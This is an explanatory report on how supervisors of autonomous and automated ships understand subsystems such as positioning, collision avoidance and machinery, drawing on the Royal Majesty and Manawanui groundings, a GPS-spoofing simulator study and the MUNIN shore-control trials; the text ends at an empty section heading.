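# Operators' mental models of autonomous ship subsystems, and how AI changes them

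## What supervisors need to know about a ship's subsystems

An autonomous ship is one that can perform some of its functions without a person acting. Regulators call it a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, distinguishes four degrees of autonomy, from a crewed ship with automated systems and decision support to a ship that decides and acts by itself. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, expect staff ashore to keep monitoring even a fourth-degree ship and to step in when the automation cannot resolve a situation. The supervisor is the person who monitors the ship and steps in, whether aboard or in a remote operations centre on land.

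A supervisor has little to do while the automation is handling the situation. When it no longer can, the supervisor often has only minutes to work out which part of the ship is at fault, what else depends on that part and what the ship will do next. Supervisors therefore need to understand the ship's subsystems beforehand. A subsystem is a component with its own function, such as positioning or machinery. Psychologists call this kind of knowledge a mental model, meaning a person's lasting understanding of what a system does, what it depends on, how it behaves in each mode and how it fails.

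Officers on conventional ships need such models too, but they have other things to fall back on. Lützhöft and Porathe, in a chapter of Lützhöft and Earthy's collection *Human-Centred Autonomous Shipping* (2024), describe a bridge officer who builds a picture of the traffic by looking out of the window and combining the view with radar, the electronic chart, weather forecasts and other ships' radio broadcasts of their positions. Engine rooms already run unattended for periods, with alarms to call the engineers. In both places the crew is the backup and can turn a valve by hand if necessary. A supervisor ashore can't look out of the window or operate equipment by hand, and learns almost everything about the ship through the subsystems he or she is there to check.

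### From the sensors to the shore

In a review of 100 studies, Zhang and colleagues divide a ship's automation into navigation, guidance and control. Navigation here means finding out where the ship is and what surrounds it. A satellite receiver supplies the ship's position and movement over the ground, and a gyrocompass supplies its heading. Radar, cameras and laser scanners detect other vessels, many of which also broadcast their position and course over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The perception subsystem combines these data into a list of objects, each with a position, course and speed.

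The guidance subsystem handles planning and collision avoidance. It uses the list of objects, the chart and the voyage plan to produce a path for the ship, applying the COLREGs (the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea). Motion control turns the path into commands for the rudder, propellers and thrusters. Machinery delivers the force to move the ship. It also generates the electricity that powers every sensor and computer at the start of the chain.

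The communications link carries data from the ship's subsystems ashore and commands back to the ship. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes operators' work ashore as ranging from passive monitoring, through tactical control, in which the operator influences the automation's decisions, to direct control of the ship's functions. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, assumes that the link will sometimes fail and that the ship must then find its own solution. Supervisors therefore also need to know what the ship will do when the link fails.

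Some parts of the chain are more dependable than others. Porathe regards the combination of electronic chart, satellite positioning and autopilot as mature, because it keeps a ship from running aground as long as all three are sound and the weather is not too extreme. Avoiding other ships is harder to automate, partly because the COLREGs require action "in ample time" and "good seamanship" without putting numbers on either.

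A hypothetical case shows how a fault spreads from one subsystem to another. A ship is following a planned track due north at 12 knots. Its faulty gyrocompass reads 357 degrees when its true heading is 000. A workboat without AIS is four nautical miles away, two degrees on the port bow, heading due south at 12 knots. The vessels are meeting head-on, so under the COLREGs both should turn to starboard.

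The radar measures the workboat's direction relative to the ship's own bow, and the perception subsystem adds the compass heading to place the boat on the chart. The three-degree error in the heading therefore rotates the apparent position and motion of everything the radar detects. Because the vessels are closing at 24 knots, the rotation gives the workboat's relative motion a false sideways component of 24 × sin 3°, or about 1.3 knots. Perception then adds the ship's own velocity, which comes from the satellite receiver and is correct, so the workboat appears to steer 174 degrees instead of 180. If the collision-avoidance subsystem counts a meeting as head-on only when the two courses lie within five degrees of opposite, it will classify the workboat as a vessel crossing from port, which has to give way.

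The supervisor might see the message that Porathe uses to illustrate a remote operator's display: "Give-way vessel on port bow. Rule 17 applies. Keep course and speed". The message is clear and cites the right rule for the situation as the system computed it, and no alarm has sounded.

A supervisor who knows where to look can find traces of the fault. The ship's heading differs from its course over the ground by three degrees, though that looks exactly like a correction for a current pushing the ship to starboard. The radar echo of any nearby coast lies at an angle to the charted coastline. A forward camera shows the workboat bow-on. If the autopilot had steered by compass alone, the ship would have wandered off its track and somebody would probably have noticed, but motion control that follows the satellite position removes that symptom. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about process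 plants that ship researchers still draw on, Bainbridge (1983) warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against its effects until they are beyond control.

### Mental models, situation awareness and trust

Researchers have not agreed on what a mental model is. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, reviewed the definitions then in use and chose to define mental models by their purpose, as whatever allows people to describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. They admitted that this makes "mental model" nearly a synonym for "knowledge". ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* reports a field study of eight petrochemical panel operators, after which the researchers widened their definition beyond how the system works to include how it fails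 and which workarounds exist. Failures are surely the larger part of what a supervisor needs to understand, since they are the reason a supervisor is needed.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of the present moment. The usual definition, which the psychologist Mica Endsley gave in 1988 and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) repeats, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The compass case shows how a supervisor's mental model affects situation awareness. The supervisor reads both numbers correctly, 357 and 000 (level 1), but wrongly attributes the difference to a current (level 2) and so wrongly expects the workboat to keep clear (level 3). Both errors occur because the supervisor's mental model doesn't connect heading with perception.

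Trust differs from a mental model, since people can trust a system of which they have hardly any model. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability, and distinguishes it from reliance, which is behaviour. Lee and See think trust matters most where the automation is too complex for anyone to understand completely. They want trust to match the system's real capability, which they call calibration. They also want functional specificity, meaning that a person's trust should differ between sub-functions and modes instead of attaching to the system as a whole. A supervisor might be right to trust the ship to hold its track and to doubt its classification of a close meeting, but can do both only if he or she thinks of these as the work of separate subsystems.

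### What the model has to contain

Porathe uses the blackout of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* off the Norwegian coast on 23 March 2019 as a warning to designers of remote operations centres, although the ship was not autonomous. Between five and nine that morning, the diesel generators raised 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. Each alarm cleared within seconds, and the ship sailed on into 15-metre waves with 1,373 people aboard. In the early afternoon the generators began shutting down automatically to avoid damage, and at 13:58 the ship lost all power and propulsion close to a lee shore. It came within a ship's length of grounding. Working from an interim investigation report and press coverage, Porathe presumes that the engine crew did not realise the warnings might lead to a sudden shutdown.

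A useful model of those generators would have contained the following:

- their function, which was to supply the whole ship, including the electric motors that drove it;
- their inputs, among them lubricating oil and the sensors that report its level and pressure;
- their modes, including a protective shutdown that acts without asking anyone on the bridge or in the engine room;
- their limits, since an oil level that suffices in calm water may not suffice when the oil sloshes about in the sump;
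- the signs of coming failure, here a scatter of brief alarms that clear by themselves;
- their links to the rest of the ship, and to each other, because heavy seas act on every engine at once.

Supervisors do not need to know how to design a diesel engine. Their job requires a different mental model from the designer's, and there is fairly strong evidence that operators do not need the designer's model. Rouse and Morris gathered studies of process control in which explicit training in theory and fundamentals did not improve operators' performance, and sometimes made it worse. Scores on tests of fundamental understanding did not predict how well people controlled the process. In electronics, one study found that technicians knew more theory right after training than three years later, but were worse at finding faults.

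*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, by Kieras and Bovair, provides a counterexample that helps to show how much knowledge is enough. People learned to operate a small panel of switches, knobs, lights and push buttons, and some of them first learned how the device worked inside from a block diagram and a few pages of text. *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, by Kieras, summarises the result: these people learned the operation, and inferred it for themselves, much more efficiently than the others. A panel of switches is very different from a ship, but the two findings are consistent if what matters is the kind of knowledge. A block diagram shows which part feeds which, and from that a person can work out what to do. Thermodynamics does not provide that kind of knowledge. In the compass case, the supervisor needs to know that perception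 uses the heading, but not the mathematics by which it combines its sources.

Bainbridge gives another reason why a copy of the designer's model would not help much. A computer that follows fully specified rules makes decisions faster, and using more variables, than a person can, so nobody can check in real time that it is following the rules correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions are acceptable, drawing on seamanship and knowledge of the ship's weak points.

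Supervisors need a mental model as well as written procedures. Rouse and Morris found procedures at least as useful as principles for the tasks that procedures cover. But nobody can write and validate a procedure for a situation that nobody foresaw, and ships keep supervisors for those situations. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

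### How models form, and what reliable automation does to them

Supervisors build their mental models mostly from experience, but also from training courses, manuals and displays. According to Bainbridge, knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use, with feedback on how well it works. People who are taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand much of it, and will not remember it when they need it, because recall depends on frequent use.

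Automation that works well removes this feedback, because supervisors who never intervene do not find out when they would have intervened wrongly. Watching is a poor substitute, and most people cannot do it for long. Bainbridge cites laboratory work on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who take over suddenly also lack the up-to-date knowledge of the process that they would have built up by controlling it manually. In the plants Bainbridge knew, manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire this knowledge.

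The ironies in the title follow from this. The designer automates what can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary set of hard tasks. The operator then has to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual, after a long period in which that skill has decayed. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge also reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of their former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The same worry applies to any remote operations centre that recruits its first supervisors from ships' bridges.

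Experiments give Bainbridge some support. Rouse and Morris describe one by Kessel and Wickens, who trained some people to detect failures while controlling a system by hand and others while monitoring an automatic controller. When both groups later monitored automation, those with manual training detected failures better. Kessel and Wickens concluded that manual control had taught people which cues to use. However, another study that Rouse and Morris discuss seems at first to reach nearly the opposite result. They attribute part of the difficulty to the mental effort of using the extra information.

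Experience can also leave errors uncorrected. In several studies, physics students kept their naive ideas about motion after university teaching had given them the correct ones. Rouse and Morris suggest that this happens because everyday life seldom contradicts the naive ideas. Similarly, a supervisor may hold a wrong belief about a dependable subsystem for years without encountering a case that would show it to be wrong.

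Researchers studying remote ship operation now commonly explain this with the perceptual cycle model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser published in 1976. In this model, a person's expectations guide what they look for and do, their actions bring new information, and that information confirms or revises the expectations. An organised expectation built from past experience is called a schema. Lynch, Banks and colleagues chose the model in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* because it places a decision in its setting and shows why a mistaken action made sense at the time. In the compass case, the schema "heading and course differ because of current" leads the supervisor to check the tidal forecast. If the forecast shows some current, the supervisor keeps the schema and doesn't examine the radar overlay. A different schema would have led to a different check. The model is better at describing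 such a sequence afterwards than at predicting which schema a person will use, and it doesn't specify how strong a contradiction must be before someone gives up an expectation.

### Finding out what a supervisor understands

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they have to infer it. The best-known instrument, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, measures situation awareness instead. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks, for example, where the nearest vessel is, whether it must give way, and whether it will pass ahead or astern. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's record. This gives an objective score but interrupts the task. The experimenter also cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether the participant missed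 a reading or misunderstood it.

Prediction tasks come closer to measuring the operator's mental model. The researcher describes or shows a situation and asks what the ship will do next, or what will happen if the gyrocompass fails. Rouse and Morris still urge caution. In several experiments, researchers had found that participants gave the wrong weight to a system's past states when predicting its behaviour, and had concluded that the participants' mental models were faulty. The participants might equally have been attending to different features of the display from those the experimenters had in mind, and have built the best model those features allowed.

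In interviews, people can describe their understanding at length and mention workarounds that no test would have covered. But experts seem to hold much of what they know as patterns, which are hard to put into words. Interviewers with an engineering background may also assume that operators think like engineers.

Questionnaires that ask people whether they understood are the easiest method to use and the least trustworthy. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. One reason is that people do not know what information they have missed. A poor mental model makes this worse because it also shapes what a person thinks there is to know. When navigators report that a new display helped them understand the ship, their reports are evidence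 of how they feel, and a test with right and wrong answers is needed to establish whether they understood.

### Showing and explaining

All of this applies to any automation. An AI-enabled subsystem is one whose behaviour comes at least partly from a model learned from data, such as a detector trained to recognise vessels from labelled camera images. A planner that uses rules or cost functions written by engineers is automated but not AI-enabled, however complicated it is. Both kinds can be part of the same chain, as when a hand-written planner acts on objects that a learned detector has found.

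Endsley distinguishes two ways designers can help a supervisor understand either kind, transparency and explainability. Transparency supports situation awareness by showing, in real time on the working display, what a system perceives, what it has decided and what it plans to do. Explainability means giving reasons for an action or recommendation, usually afterwards, mainly to improve the mental model the person will bring to the next occasion. In Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, the information that people and automation need to share covers the task, the state of the automation, and the division of work between them. In the compass case, transparency would put the workboat's computed course and the heading source on the screen. An explanation would state that the ship held its course because it had classified the meeting as a crossing, and give the reason it had not classified it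 as head-on.

Endsley doubts that people have time for complex explanations during a fast task, and expects transparency to be more useful then. The National Academies report a contrary view, that people in demanding conditions are too busy to evaluate a system's workings at all, so they have to learn them from briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards. This debate grew out of military operations, and ships are slower. Porathe thinks a supervisor of several vessels will need minutes rather than seconds to respond to a call from one of them. That may leave time for a short explanation on the display, although a supervisor who has just turned away from another ship will spend some of those minutes finding out where this one is.

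## Royal Majesty and Manawanui: groundings in which crews misjudged the automation

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Massachusetts in 1995, and the New Zealand navy ship *Manawanui* hit a Samoan reef in 2024. Both ships had full crews and conventional automation, without AI, so the accidents provide a baseline for judging what AI adds to a supervisor's difficulties.

On *Royal Majesty*, the positioning subsystem degraded quietly, and nobody noticed for 33 hours. On *Manawanui*, the officers saw within about a minute that the ship was not responding, but they did not know the autopilot was on.

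### How Royal Majesty lost its position

*Royal Majesty* left St George's, Bermuda, at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard, bound for Boston, 677 nautical miles away. At about 12:30 the navigator compared the ship's two position receivers, one using GPS satellites and the other using Loran-C, a network of radio stations on land. Their positions agreed to within about a mile. The satellite signal first dropped out at 12:52, and at about 13:12 it disappeared for good. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the loss to a loose cable at the GPS antenna.

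The manufacturer, Raytheon, had designed the GPS receiver in the 1980s, before the satellite system was fully operational, and had given it a fallback. Without satellites it switched by itself to dead reckoning, which means estimating the position from the last known one, using the heading from the gyrocompass and the speed from the ship's log. The estimate leaves out the sideways push of wind and current. The switch produced four signals:

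- a series of chirps like a wristwatch alarm, lasting one second in all;
- the letters SOL and DR on the receiver's screen, for as long as the mode lasted;
- a change from "valid" to "invalid" in a status field of the data going to the autopilot;
- a closed electrical contact, to which an installer could connect a louder alarm.

Nobody had connected an alarm to the contact. The STN Atlas autopilot did not read the status field. Its designers had expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blank fields or a frozen position, so the autopilot accepted the dead-reckoned positions as satellite positions.

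The officers had set the autopilot to follow a programmed track and correct for drift. It could correct only for drift that appeared in the positions it received, and after 13:12 those positions showed none. Wind and sea from the east-northeast pushed the ship to the west-southwest. When the ship grounded, it was about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was, an average drift of only half a knot.

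The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoned estimate. But once the satellite signal was lost, both positions came from the same gyrocompass and log, so they had the same error. The difference between them stayed at zero however large that error became, and the alarm did not sound. A second alarm, for leaving the track, used the same false position and did not sound either.

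### The checks the officers made

The officers plotted a position on the paper chart every hour, as the master required. But they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the electronic map on the radar screen only because both relied on that receiver.

To read those coordinates, the officers had to look at the screen that showed SOL and DR. They all testified that they had not seen the letters, though their testimony indicated that they knew what the letters meant. Details in *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) make it easier to believe that they missed them. The letters were about one-sixth the size of the position digits, on a screen of 7.5 by 9 centimetres that stood on the chart table, behind a curtain at the back of the bridge. The digits looked the same as usual, so an officer could read the latitude and longitude without noticing the letters.

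Loran-C offered an independent check on GPS. It showed the right position at the grounding site, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to accept, since the ship must have been well over ten miles off its track by then. The investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The second officer said he regarded Loran-C as a backup for use if GPS failed, but it could serve that purpose only if somebody noticed the failure.

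At 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the BA buoy, which marks the southern entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It passed 1.5 miles to port at 19:20, but glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. The target was probably the AR buoy, which marks a wreck about 15 miles from BA. His radar check was independent of GPS, but by coincidence it seemed to confirm the wrong position.

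At about 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on Nantucket Island and were not generally visible from the traffic lanes. The second officer, now on watch, acknowledged the reports and did nothing. He never saw the next buoy, BB, but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. A lookout then reported blue and white water ahead. At 22:25 the ship grounded on Rose and Crown Shoal, ten miles east of Nantucket.

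Two other instruments could have exposed the error. The depth alarm was set to zero, the value used in harbour. At its usual setting of three metres under the keel, it might have sounded 40 minutes before the grounding. The one radar in use was on its six-mile range, too short to show Nantucket. When the master switched on the second radar at a twelve-mile range, moments before the impact, the island appeared less than ten miles away.

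### What the officers' model lacked

The officers had a fairly detailed model of GPS failure, based on experience. The ship's superstructure or atmospheric interference had sometimes disturbed the satellite signal for a few minutes, and the crew called these interruptions "chopping". The receiver chirped, SOL and DR appeared, the map jumped on the radar screen, and usually the autopilot's position alarm sounded. The officers had learned by trial and error to change the autopilot's mode before acknowledging the alarm, because otherwise the map would follow the bad positions.

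All this taught the officers that GPS failures are brief and obvious. But the alarm responded to jumps in position, and a clean loss of signal followed by dead reckoning produced no jump. The NTSB suspected that the officers had stopped watching the main indication (SOL and DR) and were relying on the alarm meant to back it up, a pattern the aviation researchers Wiener and Curry had called primary/backup inversion. The officers' mental model did not include silent failures. It also left out how the subsystems were linked. Most importantly, the map, the steering and both alarms depended on one receiver, and in dead-reckoning mode the receiver and its supposed check used the same inputs.

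It's not clear who could have taught them this. The second officer had joined the ship on 1 May and learned its systems in three weeks on the job, without a curriculum, checklist or exam. The owner had not bought the classroom and simulator training that STN Atlas offered. But STN Atlas did not know that the receiver would fall back on dead reckoning. During construction, it had understood that Loran-C would take over. Its course could therefore hardly have covered this fault, though it might have made the officers more familiar with malfunctions in general.

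The investigators' statement of probable cause listed the officers' overreliance on automation first, followed by training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. Lützhöft and Dekker object that such findings judge the crew in hindsight, and that data available on a screen were not necessarily observable to someone with no reason to look for them. Their account is convincing for the first thirty hours but less so for the last two, when the second officer saw lights that should not have been there, did not see a buoy he should have seen, and was questioned by the master. Even then, he ignored these signs because of the GPS position.

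The NTSB asked for changes to equipment as well as training. It wanted bridge systems to compare readings from several independent receivers and alert the crew when the readings differed. It also wanted critical alarms to sound until somebody silenced them.

### Manawanui: the wrong diagnosis

*Manawanui* steered with azimuth thrusters, propeller units that rotate to push the ship in any direction. On the evening of 5 October 2024, it was surveying uncharted water near Sinalei Reef, off the south coast of Upolu, Samoa, with 75 people aboard. The autopilot held the ship's heading on the straight runs, and while it was engaged, the thruster controls on the bridge could not turn the ship. To use them, the officer of the watch first had to switch to manual control, which the navy calls taking the ship "in hand". The crew had made the earlier turns this way.

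The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the next few minutes from the voyage data recorder:

- 18:11:13: the ship turns, in hand, to a heading of 340 degrees, towards land.
- 18:13:08, approximately: it is back in autopilot.
- 18:14:47: the officer uses the thruster controls to turn to starboard, and the thrusters do not follow.
- 18:15:57: he tells his supervisor that there is "no steering to starboard".
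- 18:16:43: he orders both thrusters astern at 80% power, and soon at 100%.
- 18:17:59: the ship touches the reef at about 10.7 knots.
- 18:27:40: with the autopilot disengaged, the crew regain control of the thrusters.

The officers believed that thruster control had failed, and this seemed to be confirmed when the power rose as ordered but the thrusters kept pointing ahead. The attempt to stop the ship therefore sped it up from about 6 knots. It travelled another 365 metres across the reef before it stuck. Everyone survived, but the ship caught fire, capsized and sank.

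The navy had a bridge card for a thruster control failure. Its first step was to switch from autopilot to manual control, and its second, if that did not work, was to take all thrust off the affected thruster. The officers thought they had a thruster control failure, but nobody followed the card. Their diagnosis was wrong, but the procedure would still have fixed the actual problem. They had just over three minutes to use it between the first command the ship did not respond to and the moment it hit the reef.

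Having more people on the bridge did not help at first. The captain arrived 39 seconds before the impact, and the officer reported that full astern was on but the ship was not stopping. Others arrived after the grounding and tried the backup controls, which did not respond either. Each newcomer had been given the existing diagnosis along with the problem, and nearly ten minutes passed before someone asked about taking the ship out of "auto".

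The perceptual cycle model, in which expectations guide what people look for, fits this sequence well. The crew also had recent reasons to think of machinery failure. A thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand by a day, and at 18:13:36, about half a minute after the autopilot came on, the recorder picked up the officer and his supervisor discussing machinery breakdown drills. Either may have influenced them, but this is a guess.

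The officer's error was partly one of situation awareness, since he lost track of which mode the ship was in. He presumably knew that both modes existed, because the ship had switched between them twice in the previous ten minutes, but his mental model did not connect the symptom to the mode. To someone working the thruster controls, an engaged autopilot looks just like a thruster failure, so the mode is the first thing to check. Someone who knew the pattern could have seen a difference, because in autopilot the port thruster stayed in line with the ship while the starboard one steered. The investigators used this pattern to work out the mode from the recording.

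Lützhöft and Dekker list three conditions that make automation surprise people: it acts without an immediately preceding command, its users have gaps in their mental models, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. *Royal Majesty* met all three. *Manawanui*'s autopilot, however, initiated nothing and only held its existing heading. Mode confusion can therefore occur with quite simple automation if people switch modes often and the active mode is easy to overlook.

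### What the Manawanui inquiry said about training

The New Zealand Defence Force's Court found gaps in the training of everyone responsible for the ship's movements that evening. The officer of the watch held the navy's endorsement for this ship but had not completed the courses required for it. His supervisor had no endorsement and had not finished the azimuth thruster courses either. The captain also lacked the endorsement. No authoritative document set out what training the ship required, and the Court thought this explained why officers had received different amounts.

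The crew also lacked practice. They had planned engineering breakdown drills for late that morning but dropped them because the ship was close to the reef. Since entering service, the ship had never completed a work-up, the navy's programme for preparing a crew for its tasks.

The Court criticised the navy's written procedures at length, finding some missing, some contradictory and some ignored. But the relevant bridge card existed and was correct. Nobody thought of it under pressure, which suggests a lack of practice more than a fault in the paperwork. The Court's recommendations include a syllabus for every qualification and rules for requalifying, but not a clearer indication of the active mode at the thruster controls. That seems an omission, since even a well-trained officer can forget which mode is on.

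### Corrupted positions in the Plymouth simulator

A ship can now lose its GPS position to spoofing as well as to a loose cable. In spoofing, an attacker transmits false satellite signals that the receiver accepts as genuine. *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot should have read the receiver's status field, but doing so would not reveal spoofing, because the receiver reports the false position as valid.

Researchers in Plymouth, England, tested how navigators cope with false satellite positions, first with 75 final-year navigation cadets and later with a group of serving navigators that included a marine pilot and several younger officers. Teams of five or six stood a ten-minute watch in a full bridge simulator, on a 393-metre container ship passing Land's End through banks of fog. The researchers moved the ship's satellite position 300 metres to the east every two minutes.

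The cadets and the less experienced officers took eight minutes on average to notice the error, by which time the position was 1.2 kilometres out. Some cadets then struggled to tell in which direction it was wrong. They could have seen the discrepancy at once by laying the radar picture over the electronic chart. The senior navigators spotted the error almost immediately and needed about 15 seconds to confirm and report it. They then used two methods that don't rely on satellites: fixes by radar range and bearing, and parallel index lines, which show on the radar how far a fixed landmark should stay from the ship's track.

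In a questionnaire beforehand, 82.5% of the cadets said they trusted their navigation systems only slightly. Yet they relied on the false position for eight minutes, so being wary of technology in general evidently doesn't help people know what to check.

A second exercise resembled *Manawanui*'s last minutes. As the ship entered the port of Valencia, the rudder jammed hard to port and the engine went to full ahead. Every team noticed within seconds, but the teams hesitated for about 40 seconds on average before starting an emergency response. The researchers had made the grounding unavoidable, so the exercise cannot show whether a faster response would save a ship.

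These results probably overstate how well the participants would normally detect drift. They had just answered questions about cyber security and had to stay alert for only ten minutes. The drift was also fast, at nearly five knots, about ten times the rate at which *Royal Majesty* left its track. At *Royal Majesty*'s rate, the error after eight minutes would have been about 125 metres. The senior navigators said they would have missed a more gradual drift, or one that began while they were busy altering course.

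## The MUNIN trials: bridge and engine control room moved ashore

The crews of *Royal Majesty* and *Manawanui* misjudged their automation while aboard, where they could see out from the bridge and had engineers close to the machinery. MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks), a European Union project, examined what would change if the people watching the automation sat in an office ashore. It began in September 2012 and ran for three years, with seven partners and a budget of 3.8 million euros, according to Porathe (2014), in *Human Factors in Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels*. The ship was a simulated dry bulk carrier, 200 metres long with a deadweight of 57,000 tonnes.

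MUNIN's *Final Report Summary* describes a ship that sails without people only in the deep sea and takes a crew aboard for the approach to port. While no crew is aboard, the ship's own systems keep the lookout, adjust the route, avoid other vessels and run the engine. The collision-avoidance subsystem used a formal version of the COLREGs, so its behaviour was programmed rather than learned. The project wanted "deterministic systems that are doing exactly what they were told to do".

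The shore control centre was part of the concept before the project began. MUNIN argued that without it, the ship would need extremely complex software to handle every eventuality. People ashore would deal with the rare cases that were too hard to automate, which is the arrangement Bainbridge had warned about.

### The control centre

Each operator was to monitor six ships. Six nautical officers helped decide what the operator should see, which came to 145 items of information in nine groups (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015, *Final Report*). Each ship had a dashboard with one panel per group, and each panel showed a green, yellow or red flag. An operator therefore watched 54 flags representing 870 items. Yellow meant that something deserved attention, and red meant that it needed immediate action. A flag changed from green only when a value had crossed a preset threshold and the ship's own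 controller could not correct it.

A set of rings beside each dashboard showed whether the ship was under autonomous, remote or manual control, or in a fail-to-safe mode. The workstation also had a sea chart, a radar picture, a weather chart and a display of the ship's movements.

The operator could change a ship's course and speed from the desk. For anything harder, the operator asked a coordinator, whom MUNIN called the supervisor, to bring in a captain or an engineer. The captain made the final decision and could steer the ship with a joystick from a separate room.

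### What happened in the trials

Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015), in *From desk to field*, put four master mariners and one ship engineer through five scenarios in two days. The participants had spent between 3 and 18 years at sea. They received about two hours of preparation, half of it practice on the system. The mariners took turns as operator and captain, and a project member played the coordinator. These were the scenarios:

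- an injection pump on the engine failed, raising a yellow flag;
- a second engine fault, which the researchers call a carry water overflow, also raised a yellow flag;
- another ship did not follow the COLREGs, and the flag went red;
- heavy weather took the flag from yellow to red, and the automatic weather routing failed;
- the captain steered the ship through a channel to its anchorage and transferred control to a crew that had boarded.

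One operator, busy with several tasks, missed an alarm on the screen. A participant said they would probably miss any alarm that made no sound. Some alarms failed to appear when they should have, and others appeared when little time was left because their thresholds were badly chosen. Participants found it hard to judge how critical a situation was and how it would develop, although some foresaw that a yellow flag would turn red.

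In the collision scenario, the operator thought he could resolve the situation himself and later admitted that he "called the captain late". In the engine scenario, the operator knew he lacked the technical competence and soon asked for the engineer. Neither had a rule for when to ask for help. In these scenarios, knowing the limits of one's own understanding seems to have been more useful than partial expertise.

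Captains, by contrast, knew nothing about the situation until someone called them. They then had to learn about it from the operator and the shared displays under time pressure, much like the officers who arrived on *Manawanui*'s bridge after the grounding.

Man and colleagues concluded that a control centre should not imitate a ship's bridge. They wanted alarms to come earlier ashore than aboard, and to show whether a value is rising or falling. They also wanted sound and pictures from the ship so that operators could verify an alarm. They questioned the division of roles as well.

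MacKinnon and colleagues were more positive. They called the tests of the control centre mostly successful and found that the hypothesis of one operator for six ships "cannot be declined". The tests support this hypothesis only weakly, because the early sessions covered single events on one ship at a time, and operators still had trouble. The project added a session in May 2015 with alerts on one or two ships at once and radio calls as a distraction, but coping with a few short simulations does not establish that one person can look after six ships for a whole watch.

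### The cues that stay on the ship

Crews learn about their ship from more than its instruments. Man and colleagues mention the view, the ship's motion and its response to the controls. Man and Persson (2026), in *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, add vibration, machinery noise and the smell of burning insulation. Han, Abeysiriwardhane and colleagues (2025), in *Situation awareness information requirement for marine engine room monitoring*, point out that engineers on patrol find small steam leaks that barely change the level in the bilge wells, where the sensors are. The table shows roughly which subsystem crews learn about from each cue.

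| Cue aboard | What it can reveal | Subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| View outside | lights, landmarks and traffic that contradict the display | positioning, perception, collision avoidance |
| Rolling, pitching, slamming | a speed or heading that does not suit the sea | motion control, route planning |
| The feel of a turn | a slow or weak response to the rudder | motion control |
| Vibration and sound | an engine or pump that runs differently from yesterday | machinery |
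| Smell | overheated wiring, leaking fuel | electrical power, fuel |
| Heat and touch | a hot bearing or pipe | lubrication, cooling |
| Colour of exhaust gas or oil | poor combustion, contaminated oil | engine, lubrication |

These cues reach the crew independently of the automation. *Royal Majesty*'s lookouts saw the red lights on Nantucket without relying on the GPS receiver, so the lights could have exposed the receiver's error. Ashore, a camera and a microphone can restore some of what the operator has lost, but they are also subsystems that can fail, and the operator needs to know how they fail.

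### Was "ship sense" lost?

Man and colleagues call the skill of handling a ship by combining such cues "ship sense", and they list its loss among the gaps they found in the control centre. Their trials did not measure this loss, since nobody performed the same scenarios on a bridge with motion and sound for comparison.

The researchers inferred the loss by diagramming what a ship handler relies on aboard and what an operator relies on ashore, then looking for the differences in the recordings and interviews. They also had reason to expect what they found, since *Situation awareness in remote control centres for unmanned ships* (Porathe, Prison and Man, 2014) had set out the problem before the trials. Participants did complain that "we don't feel the wave, the sound of the engines", which is good evidence of what mariners missed, but not of what caused their mistakes.

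The mistakes could have other causes, such as the unfinished software, silent or late alarms, and the participants having had only an hour of practice. The best-supported gap is in the organisation of the centre, which allowed an operator to call the captain too late. The diagram did not predict this gap.

There is more testimony about machinery. Man and Persson visited Nordic ferries and shore centres and drew on 44 professionals, 17 of them engineers or technical experts. Engineers described noticing abnormal sounds and smells before a developing fault reached its alarm threshold. Again, nobody measured how often they do so, or how often they are wrong. Van der Want and Hasselaar (2019), in *Elements of Smart Shipping*, note that unmanned engine rooms have been common for many years, so an engineer asleep in a cabin, like one ashore, doesn't hear the pump. Being aboard helps such an engineer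 mainly after the alarm, when he or she can go and inspect the machinery.

### What an engineer needs to know

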